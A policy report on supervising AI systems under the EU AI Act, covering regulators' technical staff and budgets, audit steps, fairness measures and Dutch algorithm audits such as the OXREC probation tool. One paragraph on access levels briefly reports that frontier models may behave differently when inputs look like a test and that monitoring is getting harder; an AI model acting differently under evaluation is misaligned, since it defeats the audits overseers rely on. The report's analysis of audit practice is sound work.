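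Which authority supervises a tool depends on who owns the companies, not on how risky the software is. If the model's maker bought the Dublin firm, supervision of the firm's tool would probably move to the AI Office in Brussels, although the tool and the people it ranks would be the same. An equality body that had spent a year building a working relationship with the WRC would then have to start again with the AI Office.

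### Nothing connects the rights bodies

The amended Article 77 obliges market surveillance authorities and rights bodies to help each other, but no procedure links rights bodies to one another. The Irish Act has the same gap. It sets up a cooperation forum for the competent authorities, which include only two of the nine rights bodies, the Data Protection Commission and the media regulator Coimisiún na Meán. The cooperation agreements it provides for are between market surveillance authorities, or between one of them and another body such as IHREC or the police. If every rights body wanted an agreement with every supervisor, Ireland would need more than 120 agreements, compared with at most nine if it had a single supervisor.

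In the Cork case, IHREC and the Data Protection Commission might both request the technical file. Each would explain separately why it needs the documents, and the WRC might send them different parts. IHREC would look for discrimination and the Data Protection Commission for unlawful use of personal data, and neither would have to tell the other what it found. If each office had one person who could read such a file, both would do the same work. The bodies can cooperate informally, within the limits of confidentiality, but only if someone in one office knows that the other has a case.

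IHREC has proposed a single national gateway, which could spare complainants the search for the right office and show when two bodies are asking about the same software. It would also add a step before a rights body could get documents, and IHREC already objects to market surveillance authorities acting as gatekeepers. The gateway would be safer if it could register and forward requests but not refuse them.

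## Staff, budgets and technical skills

A market surveillance authority or rights body that obtains a provider's technical file needs staff who can understand it. Most of the evidence on whether regulators have such staff concerns data protection authorities. They are a favourable case, because the GDPR has required governments since 2018 to give them the staff, money and equipment they need. Equality bodies got a comparable guarantee only in 2024, and Article 77 of the AI Act contains no such guarantee.

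### Brave's count in 2020

*Europe’s governments are failing the GDPR* (April 2020), a report by the web browser company Brave, puts the number of technical specialists in 45 European data protection authorities at 305. Brave's researchers, Johnny Ryan and Alan Toner, asked the national authorities of the EU and Britain, and Germany's regional ones, how many full-time-equivalent employees with an IT background worked on investigations or enforcement. They excluded staff who maintain the office's own computers. Only six national authorities had more than ten specialists, seven had two or fewer, and half had annual budgets of €5 million or less.

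| Country | Specialists in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Germany, federal and regional authorities | 101 |
| Spain | 36 |
| France | 28 |
| United Kingdom | 22 |
| Ireland | 21 |
| Greece | 12 |
| The other 22 countries together | 85 |

The countries in the last row averaged fewer than four specialists each. Estonia's authority had two specialists and a budget of about €750,000, which its government left unchanged in 2020. Germany's lead is smaller than it looks because a federal authority and more than a dozen regional ones shared its 101 posts, 13 of which were vacant.

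Almost certainly, far fewer than 305 people could have examined an AI system. To give the authorities the benefit of the doubt, Brave counted staff who worked on technology policy, research or certification as specialists. It counted 22 posts at Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which had 680 staff. The ICO's organisation chart, which Brave obtained through a freedom of information request, shows that these posts included an executive director, several managers, two advisers on secondment and a team that investigates cyber incidents. Only one post, a postdoctoral fellowship, had AI in its title.

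The count also included people who had not started work. Five of Greece's 12 specialists were recruits whose arrival the pandemic had delayed. Without them, only five national authorities would have had more than ten specialists.

Brave did not count outside consultants, although Austria, Belgium, Cyprus and Latvia relied on them. Because the question was about an IT background, a network engineer counted the same as a statistician. The answers don't show how many of the 305 staff had worked with a machine-learning model.

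Brave had an interest in the result, and the same document advertises its browser. But the authorities supplied the headcounts themselves, and an authority hoping for a bigger budget has no reason to overstate its staff.

### Budgets and staff since 2020

Ryan later moved to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaigning group, and collected the authorities' budgets for 2016 to 2022. According to ICCL's *5 years* (2023), their combined total for the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein doubled in that time, from €167.1 million to €337.6 million. Growth peaked at 20% in 2018, the year the GDPR took effect, fell to 2% in 2021 and recovered to 12% in 2022.

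ICCL also gives a lower total for 2022, €326.7 million. The difference equals the budgets of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, so the lower figure seems to cover the EU alone. Brave's 2020 total was almost the same, €325.9 million, but it included about €61 million for Britain's ICO, which ICCL left out. Without the ICO, the 2020 figure would be about €265 million. The budgets of EU authorities did grow, but the size of the increase is uncertain because the two reports drew on different sources.

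Funding was uneven across data protection authorities. Germany's authorities had €104.2 million between them in 2022, almost a third of the EU total, while ten authorities in the wider group still had less than €2 million each. Budgets are also hard to compare between countries. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities coordinate their work, published an overview for 2020 to 2022. EFDPO's *EDPB publishes Overview on resources made available by Member States* (2022), a notice from a federation of data protection officers, repeats the board's warning that the authorities' powers, activities and financial responsibilities may differ. For example, an authority that also handles freedom of information requests needs more money to do the same amount of data protection work.

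The board has also asked the authorities whether they have enough staff and money. *GDPR in practice* (2024), a study of these authorities by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), reports their answers. In 2022, 24 authorities said they had too few staff, and 23 said so in 2023. Twenty said in 2023 that they had too little money. Most authorities therefore still considered themselves short of staff after several years of rising budgets. These are the authorities' own judgements, and they do not distinguish technical staff from lawyers.

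Ireland's Data Protection Commission grew by nearly 80% in about five years. It had about 140 staff when Brave counted its 21 specialists. Euronews (2025) reported that its staff rose from 213 in early 2024 to 251 a year later, and that it wanted more funding for its expanding role. These totals do not show how many of the new staff can test software.

### What officials told the Fundamental Rights Agency

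Between June 2022 and June 2023, FRA researchers also held 70 interviews at the data protection authorities of all 27 EU member states. In most authorities, they spoke separately to the head, the official in charge of international cooperation and an official in charge of complaints, investigations or sanctions.

Officials from only six countries thought their authority had the staff it needed. In almost ten countries, interviewees said there were too few IT experts. One authority had two such experts, which an official there called insufficient. Another official described having to analyse the government's plan to move its data into the cloud, which required a thorough technical understanding of the plan.

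Hiring was difficult in at least eight countries, particularly where authorities must recruit through general civil service competitions, which tend to attract generalists. Interviewees from at least eight authorities also said that IT specialists with high salary expectations left for private companies once the authority had trained them. In some countries, national rules prevent the authority from offering competitive pay, and one interviewee complained that certain other public agencies could pay specialists more. One authority's staff grew by 30% in two years, but some employees left within a year and told managers or coworkers informally that pay was the only reason.

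The officials' accounts show that there is a pay gap but not how large it is, because they gave no salaries. Even a modest gap matters for a small team. If one of an authority's two specialists leaves, the authority loses half its technical knowledge, and the remaining specialist has nobody to check findings with.

The shortages extend to equipment. Some officials said their authority could not replace an outdated database or buy portable forensic devices, which investigators use to copy and examine data on site. In two countries, travel costs confined investigations to the capital.

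Most respondents said their authority had handled almost no concrete cases involving new technologies such as AI, and a majority felt unprepared for them. They blamed a lack of IT experts and a lack of time for research and test cases. Those who had handled such cases named other obstacles:

- A company's willingness to open its system depends on how far it trusts the inspector with trade secrets.
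- Information is harder to get from firms based outside the EU.
- Investigators struggle to judge whether a system uses more personal data than its purpose justifies.
- They also struggle to judge whether anyone can explain how the system reaches its results.

More IT staff would help with the last two, and only indirectly with the first two. Practical experience also helps. One official had joined a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies test new products under an authority's supervision. The staff went through the algorithm's construction in detail with the project's data scientists and learned things they would not otherwise have found out about federated learning, a way of training a model on data held in separate places.

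The AI Act was still a proposal when these interviews took place. Officials expected it to bring work such as reporting on police use of live facial recognition in public places and supervising AI sandboxes, but several did not know what their role would be. Earlier EU laws, such as those on border databases, had added to their tasks but not their budgets, and one official asked how the authority could supervise properly under so many new laws.

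FRA did not check the statements, and it promised the interviewees confidentiality, so outsiders cannot trace a complaint to a country and check that authority's accounts. None of the three officials interviewed at each authority had to be a technical specialist, so much of the testimony about technical work comes from managers and lawyers. Their views also depended on their position. In two authorities, legal officers said a lack of resources kept them from opening certain investigations, while their managers thought resources were sufficient. The figure "at least eight authorities" counts only those where interviewees raised the matter, so others may have had the same problem.

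Officials have an obvious reason to say they need more money, but outside reviews in some countries supported them. FRA reports that Lithuania's justice ministry audited staffing at the country's data protection authority in 2021 and found that it would need twice as many staff to do everything the GDPR requires. Three studies commissioned by the Dutch justice ministry confirmed that the Dutch authority was short of money.

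### Whether money is the main problem

In 2020 Ryan blamed governments for failing to equip their authorities, but three years later he concluded in the ICCL report that a lack of funding did not appear to be the main cause of weak enforcement against the largest technology companies. His chief example was Ireland, where many of these companies have their European headquarters. The Irish authority's budget had grown by about €18 million since 2016, to €23 million, and was among the five largest in the EU. Yet the EDPB had overruled most of the authority's decisions in major cross-border cases.

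This is good evidence that a large budget does not guarantee firm enforcement, but weaker evidence about what an authority with a small budget can do. It does not directly concern technical skill, because a regulator can understand a system well and still choose a mild remedy.

If a specialist costs €80,000 a year including overheads (an invented figure for a rough calculation), a team of five would cost €400,000, more than half of the Maltese authority's 2022 budget of €0.7 million. At that rate, the ICO could have doubled its 22 specialists in 2020 for about €1.8 million, or 3% of its budget. Malta's authority lacks the money for such a team, while the ICO chose to spend its money on other things. Brave made a similar point when it noted that France and Spain had larger specialist teams than the ICO at a third of its cost.

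The interviews fit this picture. FRA found that the authorities fell roughly into two groups, with newer authorities and those in smaller countries suffering more from shortages of money, people and equipment. So both of Ryan's conclusions can be right, for different authorities. A government that wants small authorities to audit AI will have to pay for the audits, while the management of a large authority may only need to hire different people.

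### Why more staff may not mean more audits

Authorities often assign new staff to complaints first. The GDPR requires them to respond to every complaint, however trivial, and many officials told FRA that complaints therefore took priority over investigations the authority starts itself. One regretted that minor disputes between private individuals kept the authority from examining cases that mattered more to the GDPR's purpose.

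The Irish authority, for example, received 11,091 new cases in the year covered by the annual report that Euronews described, about 44 for every member of staff. It resolved 10,510, so its backlog grew by almost 600. An authority in this position could hire ten more people and still need them all for casework, leaving no one for audits.

Overloaded authorities first give up the investigations that nobody has asked for. This matters especially for AI, because people seldom complain about a score they don't know they have. A fraud model that flags one group too often may produce complaints about late payments or rude letters but none about the model, so someone has to decide to examine it without being asked.

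Regulators can free up staff time by changing how they organise their work. Denmark's authority mapped its internal procedures to find wasted steps. Handling a case took two to four years in 2015 and less than one in 2022, and the authority used the time it gained for advice and public information. Spain's authority partly automated the sorting of complaints by severity. Poland's created a Department of New Technologies, whose staff monitor technical developments and write opinions for the other departments. The Polish arrangement probably protects specialists' time best, because answering ordinary complaints is not their job. FRA collected these examples from the authorities and did not test whether the changes worked.

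Nobody can tell from an authority's headcount how many audits it will complete. For example, an authority with ten specialists who spend the year on data breach reports might complete no audits of AI systems, while one with a single specialist who manages a good contractor might complete two. A ranking by staff would still put the first far ahead. A better measure would be the number of audits each authority finished and whether those audits went beyond reading documents.

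### Rights bodies in Ireland

Rights bodies outside data protection start with less technical expertise. In July 2024, before Ireland chose its nine rights bodies, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) said in its *Submission to the Public Consultation on National Implementation of EU Harmonised Rules* that it had plenty of experts in human rights and equality, including lawyers, but no in-house expertise on the problems that AI raises for fundamental rights.

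IHREC added that its duties had grown considerably since its foundation in 2014 and that its budget had not kept pace. The new duties included monitoring a UN convention on disability rights, reporting on human trafficking and overseeing certain rights after Brexit. It expected the AI Act to bring more work than the text might suggest. Staff would have to request and read technical files and take part in tests, and market surveillance authorities might refer a substantial number of serious incidents. It asked for extra money so that it could do this work without cutting back on its existing tasks.

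A year later, ICCL asked all nine bodies whether they had received extra resources. Seven replied, and none had received any or had any sign that they soon would, according to the Law Society Gazette's *More resources needed for AI regulators* (2025). The government had told some of them that it did not intend to provide any. Kris Shrishak, speaking for ICCL, said that training existing staff might be difficult because they already had enough to do.

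Shrishak also said that, as ICCL understood it, only the Data Protection Commission had the necessary technical knowledge of AI, but this was not a survey finding. Irish Legal News' *No additional funding provided to bodies gaining AI regulation powers* lists the two bodies that did not reply as the Data Protection Commission and the electoral commission. IHREC's own 2024 statement supports ICCL's claim, at least for IHREC. The survey took place a year before the new powers began to apply, so later budgets may have changed the situation.

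The nine bodies do not necessarily each need their own specialist. The list in Irish Legal News includes the Environmental Protection Agency, the Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman and the Ombudsman for the Defence Forces. The last may go years without a case involving an AI system, and a data scientist hired for such cases would have little to do and would soon look for another job. Sharing specialists would cost less but would still require money that none of the seven had received.

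### The EU's resource standard for equality bodies

Equality bodies can now cite two EU directives when they ask for money. Directive 2024/1500 covers equality between women and men at work, and Directive 2024/1499 covers the other main grounds of discrimination, such as ethnic origin, disability and age. Article 4 of each requires governments to give equality bodies the human, technical and financial resources they need to do all their work effectively. IHREC points out that this requirement covers bodies with several mandates, like itself, and that their funding should be stable and planned over several years.

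The directives do not set a minimum budget or number of staff, so a government can claim that three caseworkers are enough. The equality body then has to show which tasks it cannot perform with that staff. Comparable figures from other countries would help it show this. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1196* (2026), adopted in June 2026, lists indicators that will eventually provide such figures. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1197* (2026) applies the same list to the directive on equality at work.

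| Subject | What the country or the equality body will report | What nobody will learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | State funding for each year without the cost of premises, and other income | How much the body spends on technical work |
| Staff | Full-time equivalents employed at the end of each year | How many are specialists |
| Inquiries | Number of cases with an inquiry each year | How many concerned an AI system |
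| Access to evidence | How often the body gets the documents it needs, on a four-step scale | Whether its staff could interpret them |
| Adequacy of resources | The body's own rating, from "good" to "highly constrained" | Whether other bodies would rate the same resources alike |

The staff indicator is stricter than Brave's count because countries must report people in post, not vacancies. It is less precise for bodies with several roles, because they must estimate the share of their staff who work on equality. An office that is both ombudsman and equality body, for example, may count its one data scientist as half a staff member.

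The list covers AI directly in one place. When equality bodies rate their resources, they can give a separate rating for the "assessment of automated systems", which the European Commission defines to include AI. A body that answers "highly constrained" on this item will have an official record to show its finance ministry. The rating is subjective, and the item may not appear for every body, but it is the only part of the list that separates the ability to examine AI from general capacity.

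Governments must send the first data by 19 June 2031 and then every five years. By that first deadline, the AI Act's duties for sensitive uses such as hiring and welfare will have applied for three and a half years. An equality body that wants to argue for a specialist before the end of the decade will need other evidence, such as a published list of cases in which it could not assess a system. The scheme does not cover ombudsmen or human rights institutions that have no equality mandate.

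### Supervisors under the AI Act

The AI Act sets stricter resource requirements for market surveillance authorities. Article 70 requires governments to give them enough qualified staff and reassess their needs every year, and the Commission must consider their resources when it reviews the Act every four years, as IHREC notes. These provisions do not help an ombudsman or equality body that has no supervisory role under the Act. The six countries that had not designated any authority by June 2026 did not yet have any staff to assess.

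The EU's AI Office has also had to recruit from scratch. On 2 August 2026 it gained powers to demand documents from the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, evaluate the models and request access to them, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for companies that refuse. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible had 36 staff. In late September The New York Times reported that the office's safety unit, probably the same one, had about 40 people. Drawing on more than 20 interviews, the newspaper found that the office was still building the technical knowledge it needed and that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement, according to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

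The unit has 36 people, as many as the technical staff of Spain's data protection authority in 2020. Spain's was then the largest national team after Germany's. The comparison overstates the unit's technical capacity if its total includes lawyers and administrators. The unit's task is also harder, because it must evaluate the strongest models of some of the world's richest companies. The figure covers only one unit of the AI Office, and it is unclear whether the same people will handle the hiring tools and other systems that moved to the office's supervision in July 2026.

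If the AI Office is short of staff, this will affect rights bodies before national supervisors. The Office has fixed deadlines for answering market surveillance authorities but none for sending technical files to equality bodies, so the equality bodies' requests are the easiest to postpone.

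## What a technical audit requires

The number of specialists a regulator needs depends on what an audit involves. An audit of an AI system has seven steps. A machine-learning specialist leads at most one and may help with two others.

| Step | Who leads | Who else helps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the legal question | Lawyer | Caseworker who knows how the agency uses the system |
| 2. Obtain access | Lawyer | Machine-learning specialist, to list what to ask for |
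| 3. Get outcome data and group labels | Statistician | Data protection lawyer |
| 4. Choose a measure | Lawyer and statistician together | |
| 5. Test | Statistician | Machine-learning specialist, if the test involves running the model |
| 6. Explain the result | Machine-learning specialist for a complex model; statistician or programmer for a simple one | Caseworker |
| 7. Reach a legal conclusion | Lawyer | Statistician, to check that the figures support it |

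### The legal question

Auditors need a specific claim to test. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as evaluating evidence against a stated claim, within a stated scope and by stated criteria. An auditor could test the claim that "this fraud model flags claimants from an ethnic minority more often than others, and the agency cannot justify the difference", but "this fraud model is unfair" is too vague.

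The legal question also determines which evidence matters. Direct discrimination means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, so the auditor starts with the model's inputs. Indirect discrimination means that a seemingly neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage without good justification, so the auditor compares outcomes across groups.

### What each level of access allows

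*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access, a classification that later work still uses. The last column applies it to a benefits agency's fraud score.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's output for any input the auditor chooses | Submit invented claims that differ in one detail and compare the scores |
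| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities | See how close a claim came to the cut-off |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights, the numbers that determine how much each input counts | Trace which inputs drive the score |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, the developer's own test results | Find out whether old investigations in certain neighbourhoods shaped the model |

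Each of the first three kinds of access includes the ones above it, so an auditor with white-box access can also run queries. Outside-the-box access is separate, so an auditor can have the whole model without the training data, or all the documentation without being able to run queries.

Casper and colleagues argued that queries alone are a weak basis for an audit. A system can receive too many different inputs for an auditor to try them all, and queries don't let the auditor examine its parts separately. A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that queries are the minimum for an informative audit because they produce evidence about the system itself and work regardless of what is inside it. The two papers are compatible, since an audit can require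 queries and still need other kinds of access.

The objection about too many inputs matters less for small systems. Casper and colleagues were mainly concerned with large neural networks, but a benefits score may have only a dozen inputs with a few possible values each. An auditor can then run every combination, as Dutch inspectors did in 2025, though queries won't reveal where the weights came from. Systems built on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, may also behave differently when their inputs look like a test. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening.

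Regulators usually start with the least access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the typical black-box investigator is an external regulator who arrives after an incident, while a company that uses someone else's model typically has grey-box access. Developers' own teams have the most access. But according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), outside researchers and users often notice behaviour that controlled tests miss, so the complaints a regulator receives are evidence that the developer may not have.

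*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes how outsiders can often only query frontier models, and only if the developer agrees. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes increasing access with the stakes, so that queries and minimal information may suffice for a minor update, but a model with much stronger capabilities calls for more. A public authority with legal powers depends less on the developer's goodwill, but it has to know what to request.

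Terms for audit access can mislead because papers define them differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* classifies training data and logs as outside-the-box access, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* classifies training data as white-box access and logs as grey-box access. An office that demands "white-box access" may therefore receive the model without the data. It would do better to list the items it wants, such as the code, the weights, the training data, a year of logs and a working copy to query.

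### Outcome data and missing group labels

Suppose a welfare agency scores 10,000 claimants in a year. Group A, an ethnic minority, has 2,000 members and group B has 8,000. The score flags 300 people in group A (15%) and 640 in group B (8%) for a fraud check. An equality body needs three facts about each claimant: whether the score flagged the person, what the check found, and which group the person belongs to. The agency has the first two but often lacks the third, because the GDPR restricts the processing of data on ethnic origin, religion, health and some other sensitive matters. Age and sex are not on that list, so agencies can usually supply them.

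Article 4a of the AI Act, which the European Parliament and Council added through the Digital Omnibus, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It extends the permission to deployers and to providers of other systems, but creates no duty for them to look for bias. Several conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
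- Security measures such as pseudonymisation protect the data and limit their reuse.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
- The organisation deletes them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed them.

Two of these conditions make an outside audit harder. A literal reading of the ban on access by other parties would stop the agency from sending the equality body a list of claimants with their ethnic origin, though totals for each group would probably be acceptable. Under the deletion rule, the labels may be gone if the equality body audits the system two years later. It can ask the agency to keep the totals, which are enough for a basic comparison.

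If the agency never collected group labels, an auditor can estimate them, for instance from surnames, but mistakes in the labels tend to make a gap look smaller. Suppose the software assigns 20% of group A and 5% of group B to the wrong group. It then labels 2,000 people as A, of whom 1,600 belong to A and 400 to B. If the mistakes are unrelated to the score, 272 of these 2,000 people (13.6%) were flagged, against 668 of the 8,000 people labelled B (8.4%). The gap appears to be just over 5 points when it is actually 7.

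A national statistics office that holds data on origin may be able to match the records itself and return only totals. Software can also sort claimants into clusters with similar characteristics and pick out the clusters with unusually high flag rates. This needs no labels, but someone then has to work out who is in those clusters and whether the law protects them.

### Choosing a measure

Computer scientists have developed many ways to measure unequal treatment over the past decade, according to *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a report from Eindhoven University of Technology. These measures can give different results for the same system. For example, caseworkers might check every flagged claimant and find that 20% of the flags in each group are correct, which is 60 people in group A and 128 in group B.

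| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate: share of all claimants flagged | 15% | 8% |
| Precision: share of flags that are right | 20% | 20% |
| Wrongful flags: share of all claimants flagged without cause | 12% | 6.4% |
| Miss rate: share of real fraud that the score overlooks | Unknown | Unknown |

The provider can truthfully report that its score is equally precise for both groups, yet members of group A are almost twice as likely to face a fraud check without cause. In both groups, 80% of flags are wrong. The score flags 15% of group A and 8% of the other group, so it wrongly flags 12% of group A (15% × 80%) and 6.4% of the other group (8% × 80%). When precision is equal, any gap in flag rates produces a proportional gap in wrongful flags.

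Raising the cut-off for group A would shrink that gap. But the remaining flags would be for people with higher scores and would probably be right more often, so precision would no longer be equal. An agency generally cannot equalise every such measure when the groups differ in how often they commit fraud. Precision matters to an agency that wants to use its caseworkers' time well, and wrongful flags matter to the people who receive them. Choosing between them is partly a legal judgement, so a statistician should not make it alone.

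The agency's checks confirmed fraud in 3% of group A and 1.6% of group B. These rates don't show that group A commits more fraud, as the provider might argue, because nobody checked the 1,700 people in group A and 7,360 in group B whom the score did not flag. If 1% of those unchecked people in group A and 3% in group B were committing fraud, the real rates would be 3.9% and 4.4%, and checks based on the score would have caught 78% of the fraud in group A but only 37% in group B. The agency's records would look the same, and a new model trained on them would again learn to rate group A as higher risk.

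The agency can find out by checking some unflagged people at random, but this takes many extra checks. If it checked 500 unflagged people in group A and found five cases, the estimated rate would be 1%, with a margin from roughly 0.3% to 2.3%. Doing the same in group B would bring the total to 1,000 extra checks, more than the 940 the score produced, and nearly all the extra checks would burden innocent people.

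The choice of measure also affects how large a disparity looks. Members of group A are 1.9 times as likely to be flagged (15% against 8%), but 92% as likely to be left alone (85% against 92%). A provider will prefer the second figure because it makes the gap look smaller. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024), a guide for equality bodies, lists ambiguous thresholds among the problems still open. A body that chooses its measure before it sees the results is harder to accuse of picking the most damaging one.

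### Testing the gap

Flag rates vary by chance, so the auditor has to know whether a gap of 7 points could be an accident. The usual method is a 95% interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true gap in about 95 of 100 repetitions. For two rates it is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

standard error = √(0.15 × 0.85 / 2,000 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 8,000) ≈ 0.0085

The margin is 1.7 points either way, so the interval runs from about 5.3 to 8.7 points. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap.

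Suppose a small town has the same rates but only 100 people in group A and 400 in group B. The interval runs from about −0.5 to 14.5 points, so the test is inconclusive. The town can truthfully say that it found no statistically significant difference, but its data fit a gap of 14 points just as well as they fit no gap. An auditor would need about 235 people in group A and 940 in group B to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real gap of 7 points. A body that oversees many small towns might reach those numbers by combining their records, if the towns all use the same system in the same way.

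A large agency has the same problem when it splits the groups. Dividing group A by sex and four age bands leaves an average of 250 people in each part. More comparisons also give the auditor more chances to be wrong, because on average one in 20 will look significant where no difference exists. The statistician's job is to decide beforehand which comparisons to make and how much data they need.

### From a gap to a legal conclusion

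A gap in flag rates between groups does not show what caused it. Suppose the invented agency's score flags 25% of self-employed claimants and 5% of everyone else, whichever group they belong to. In group A, 1,000 of the 2,000 claimants are self-employed, so the score flags 250 of them and 50 of the rest, or 15% of the group. In group B, 1,200 of the 8,000 are self-employed, so it flags 300 of them and 340 of the rest, or 8%. The gap disappears when the auditor compares the two groups separately for self-employed claimants and for everyone else.

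A statistician can discover this from the agency's records without examining the model, if the records include employment status. When a model combines hundreds of inputs, the task is harder, and the auditor needs a machine-learning specialist and considerable access to the model. Casper and colleagues warn that explanations based only on querying a model are often unreliable.

The explanation does not rule out indirect discrimination, because self-employment is a neutral criterion that puts group A at a disadvantage. The agency would have to show that targeting the self-employed serves a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. A lawyer would ask how much fraud the agency recovers from these checks, how long innocent people wait for their money, and whether the agency could verify income in a less burdensome way. Statistical tests can't settle those questions, though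 it helps to know, for example, that four in five of the people flagged did nothing wrong.

### The Dutch review of nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit had to write a standard before it could audit the Dutch government's algorithms, because the government had no set of basic requirements for them. It developed one in 2021 in consultation with many government organisations. For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), it then chose algorithms in current use, looking for a large impact on citizens or businesses, a high risk of irresponsible use and a spread of policy fields. They ranged from a tool that sends traffic fines to the right address to systems that help award housing benefit or judge whether an applicant is medically fit to drive. The Court assessed them on governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT management and ethics.

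Three of the nine met all the basic requirements. Among the other six:

- The police did not check for bias in a system that forecasts where and when incidents are likely.
- The National Office for Identity Data could not verify for itself that a purchased algorithm judged the quality of passport photographs correctly.
- That office and the justice ministry's migration directorate had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what.

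Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

Most of these findings concern the organisations' controls. The police did not check for bias, but an auditor would need an outcome test to establish whether their algorithm was biased. The Court chose the nine algorithms partly for their risk, so the three passes can't be used to estimate the pass rate across the whole government. The Court's summary does not give the number or professions of its auditors, but any IT auditor would be familiar with questions about access rights and contracts.

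Dutch members of parliament later asked the justice minister to explain the objection that the Court should have judged the police system under the Police Data Act instead of the GDPR (Tweede Kamer, 2022).

The responsible state secretary promised to work on the shortcomings with the organisations involved. In October 2024 the Court reported that the government as a whole was using or had tested 433 AI systems. The government had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them and had entered only 5% in its public register of algorithms, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024).

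### An inspectorate reads the code

The Dutch justice inspectorate, a sector regulator, went further. In February 2026 it published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), its first investigation of algorithms. Between January and October 2025 it examined the tools that the probation service uses to estimate whether suspects and offenders will reoffend. The main tool, OXREC, uses 13 characteristics, such as age, income and drug use, to rate a person's risk as low, medium or high. The service uses OXREC for more than 43,500 recommendations a year, mostly to prosecutors and courts.

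The inspectors read studies and policy documents, interviewed staff, and examined the source code and its version history. They found three errors that had been present since the service introduced the tool in 2018. The software swapped the formulas for people who had and had not been in prison. It treated people imprisoned for less than six months as if they had never been in prison. It also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of the 0.571 in the published formula.

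To measure the effect, the inspectors generated every possible combination of inputs, more than 2.9 million, and calculated each score twice, once correctly and once as the service did it. For general reoffending, the service's method put 14.4% of the combinations in too low a category and 6.7% in too high a one. The inspectorate summarises this as about 21% of cases. But it counted each combination once, and some are far more common among real people, so the share of people the service put in the wrong category could be higher or lower. The inspectorate did not investigate how the errors affected recommendations or court decisions.

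A review of the documents alone could not have found the swapped formulas, because the published description was correct. Someone who could only query the tool could have checked its scores against the public formula and noticed they were wrong, but would have had to guess why. Finding the cause took someone who could read the code and compare it with the formula, which requires programming skill but no training in machine learning.

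Other findings needed a statistician. Oxford University had developed the tool with data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, and it predicted less well in the Netherlands. The original version used migration background as an input. To avoid discrimination, the Dutch version left it out by giving everyone 30.75% of its weight, the share of the Swedish prisoners who had such a background. It also treated everyone as free of severe mental illness, so people who had one scored too low. The inspectorate concluded that the service should have retrained the model, because all the weights depend on one another.

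According to its annex on method, the inspectorate consulted the data protection authority's department for algorithms, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, and a law professor who had warned in 2020 that OXREC could lead to ethnic profiling. The annex does not give the number of people who did the work. After the inspectors reported their first findings in July 2025, the probation service began to correct the software and prepare the data protection assessments it lacked. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) presented the report to parliament.

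The legal questions were harder to settle than the technical ones. The probation service had decided that OXREC was not an AI system, while the inspectorate considers it a high-risk AI system that must comply with the AI Act from 2030. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues use the case to explore where traditional statistics ends and AI begins. Shrishak and Pénicaud had expected public bodies to claim that their systems are not AI, and they urge rights bodies to interpret the Act's definition regardless of the technique a system uses.

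The inspectorate also objected to two inputs, income and a neighbourhood score, which could put people with a migration background at a disadvantage. It considered their use unlawful because the probation service had taken no additional safeguards. In answer to parliamentary questions, the government said that distinctions based on these inputs can be justified under strict conditions, and that the probation service was still investigating whether the tool contains discriminatory elements (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

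## Relying on documents written by the provider or the agency

The Dutch justice inspectors found the errors in OXREC by comparing its source code with the published formula. Most rights bodies will have no code, only a file that the provider or the agency wrote about its own system, and they must decide how much of it to believe.

### What the technical file contains

Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write the technical documentation before the system goes on sale or into use, and to keep it up to date. Under Annex IV, the provider must describe:

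- the system's intended purpose, its version and the instructions for deployers
- how it built the system, including any pre-trained models or tools from other companies
- what the system is designed to optimise, and the assumptions behind the design, including those about the people it will assess
- where the training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them
- how it tested the system, on which data and with which measures, with dated and signed reports
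- how accurate the system is overall and for particular groups
- the risks to fundamental rights, the arrangements for human oversight and the plan for monitoring after sale

The provider must also explain why its performance measures suit the system. A lawyer could start with that explanation, because a fraud score can be equally precise for two groups and still lead to fraud checks on far more innocent people in one group than in the other.

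A benefits agency that builds its own model writes the file itself, but one that buys a model may have only the instructions for use, unless its contract provides for more.

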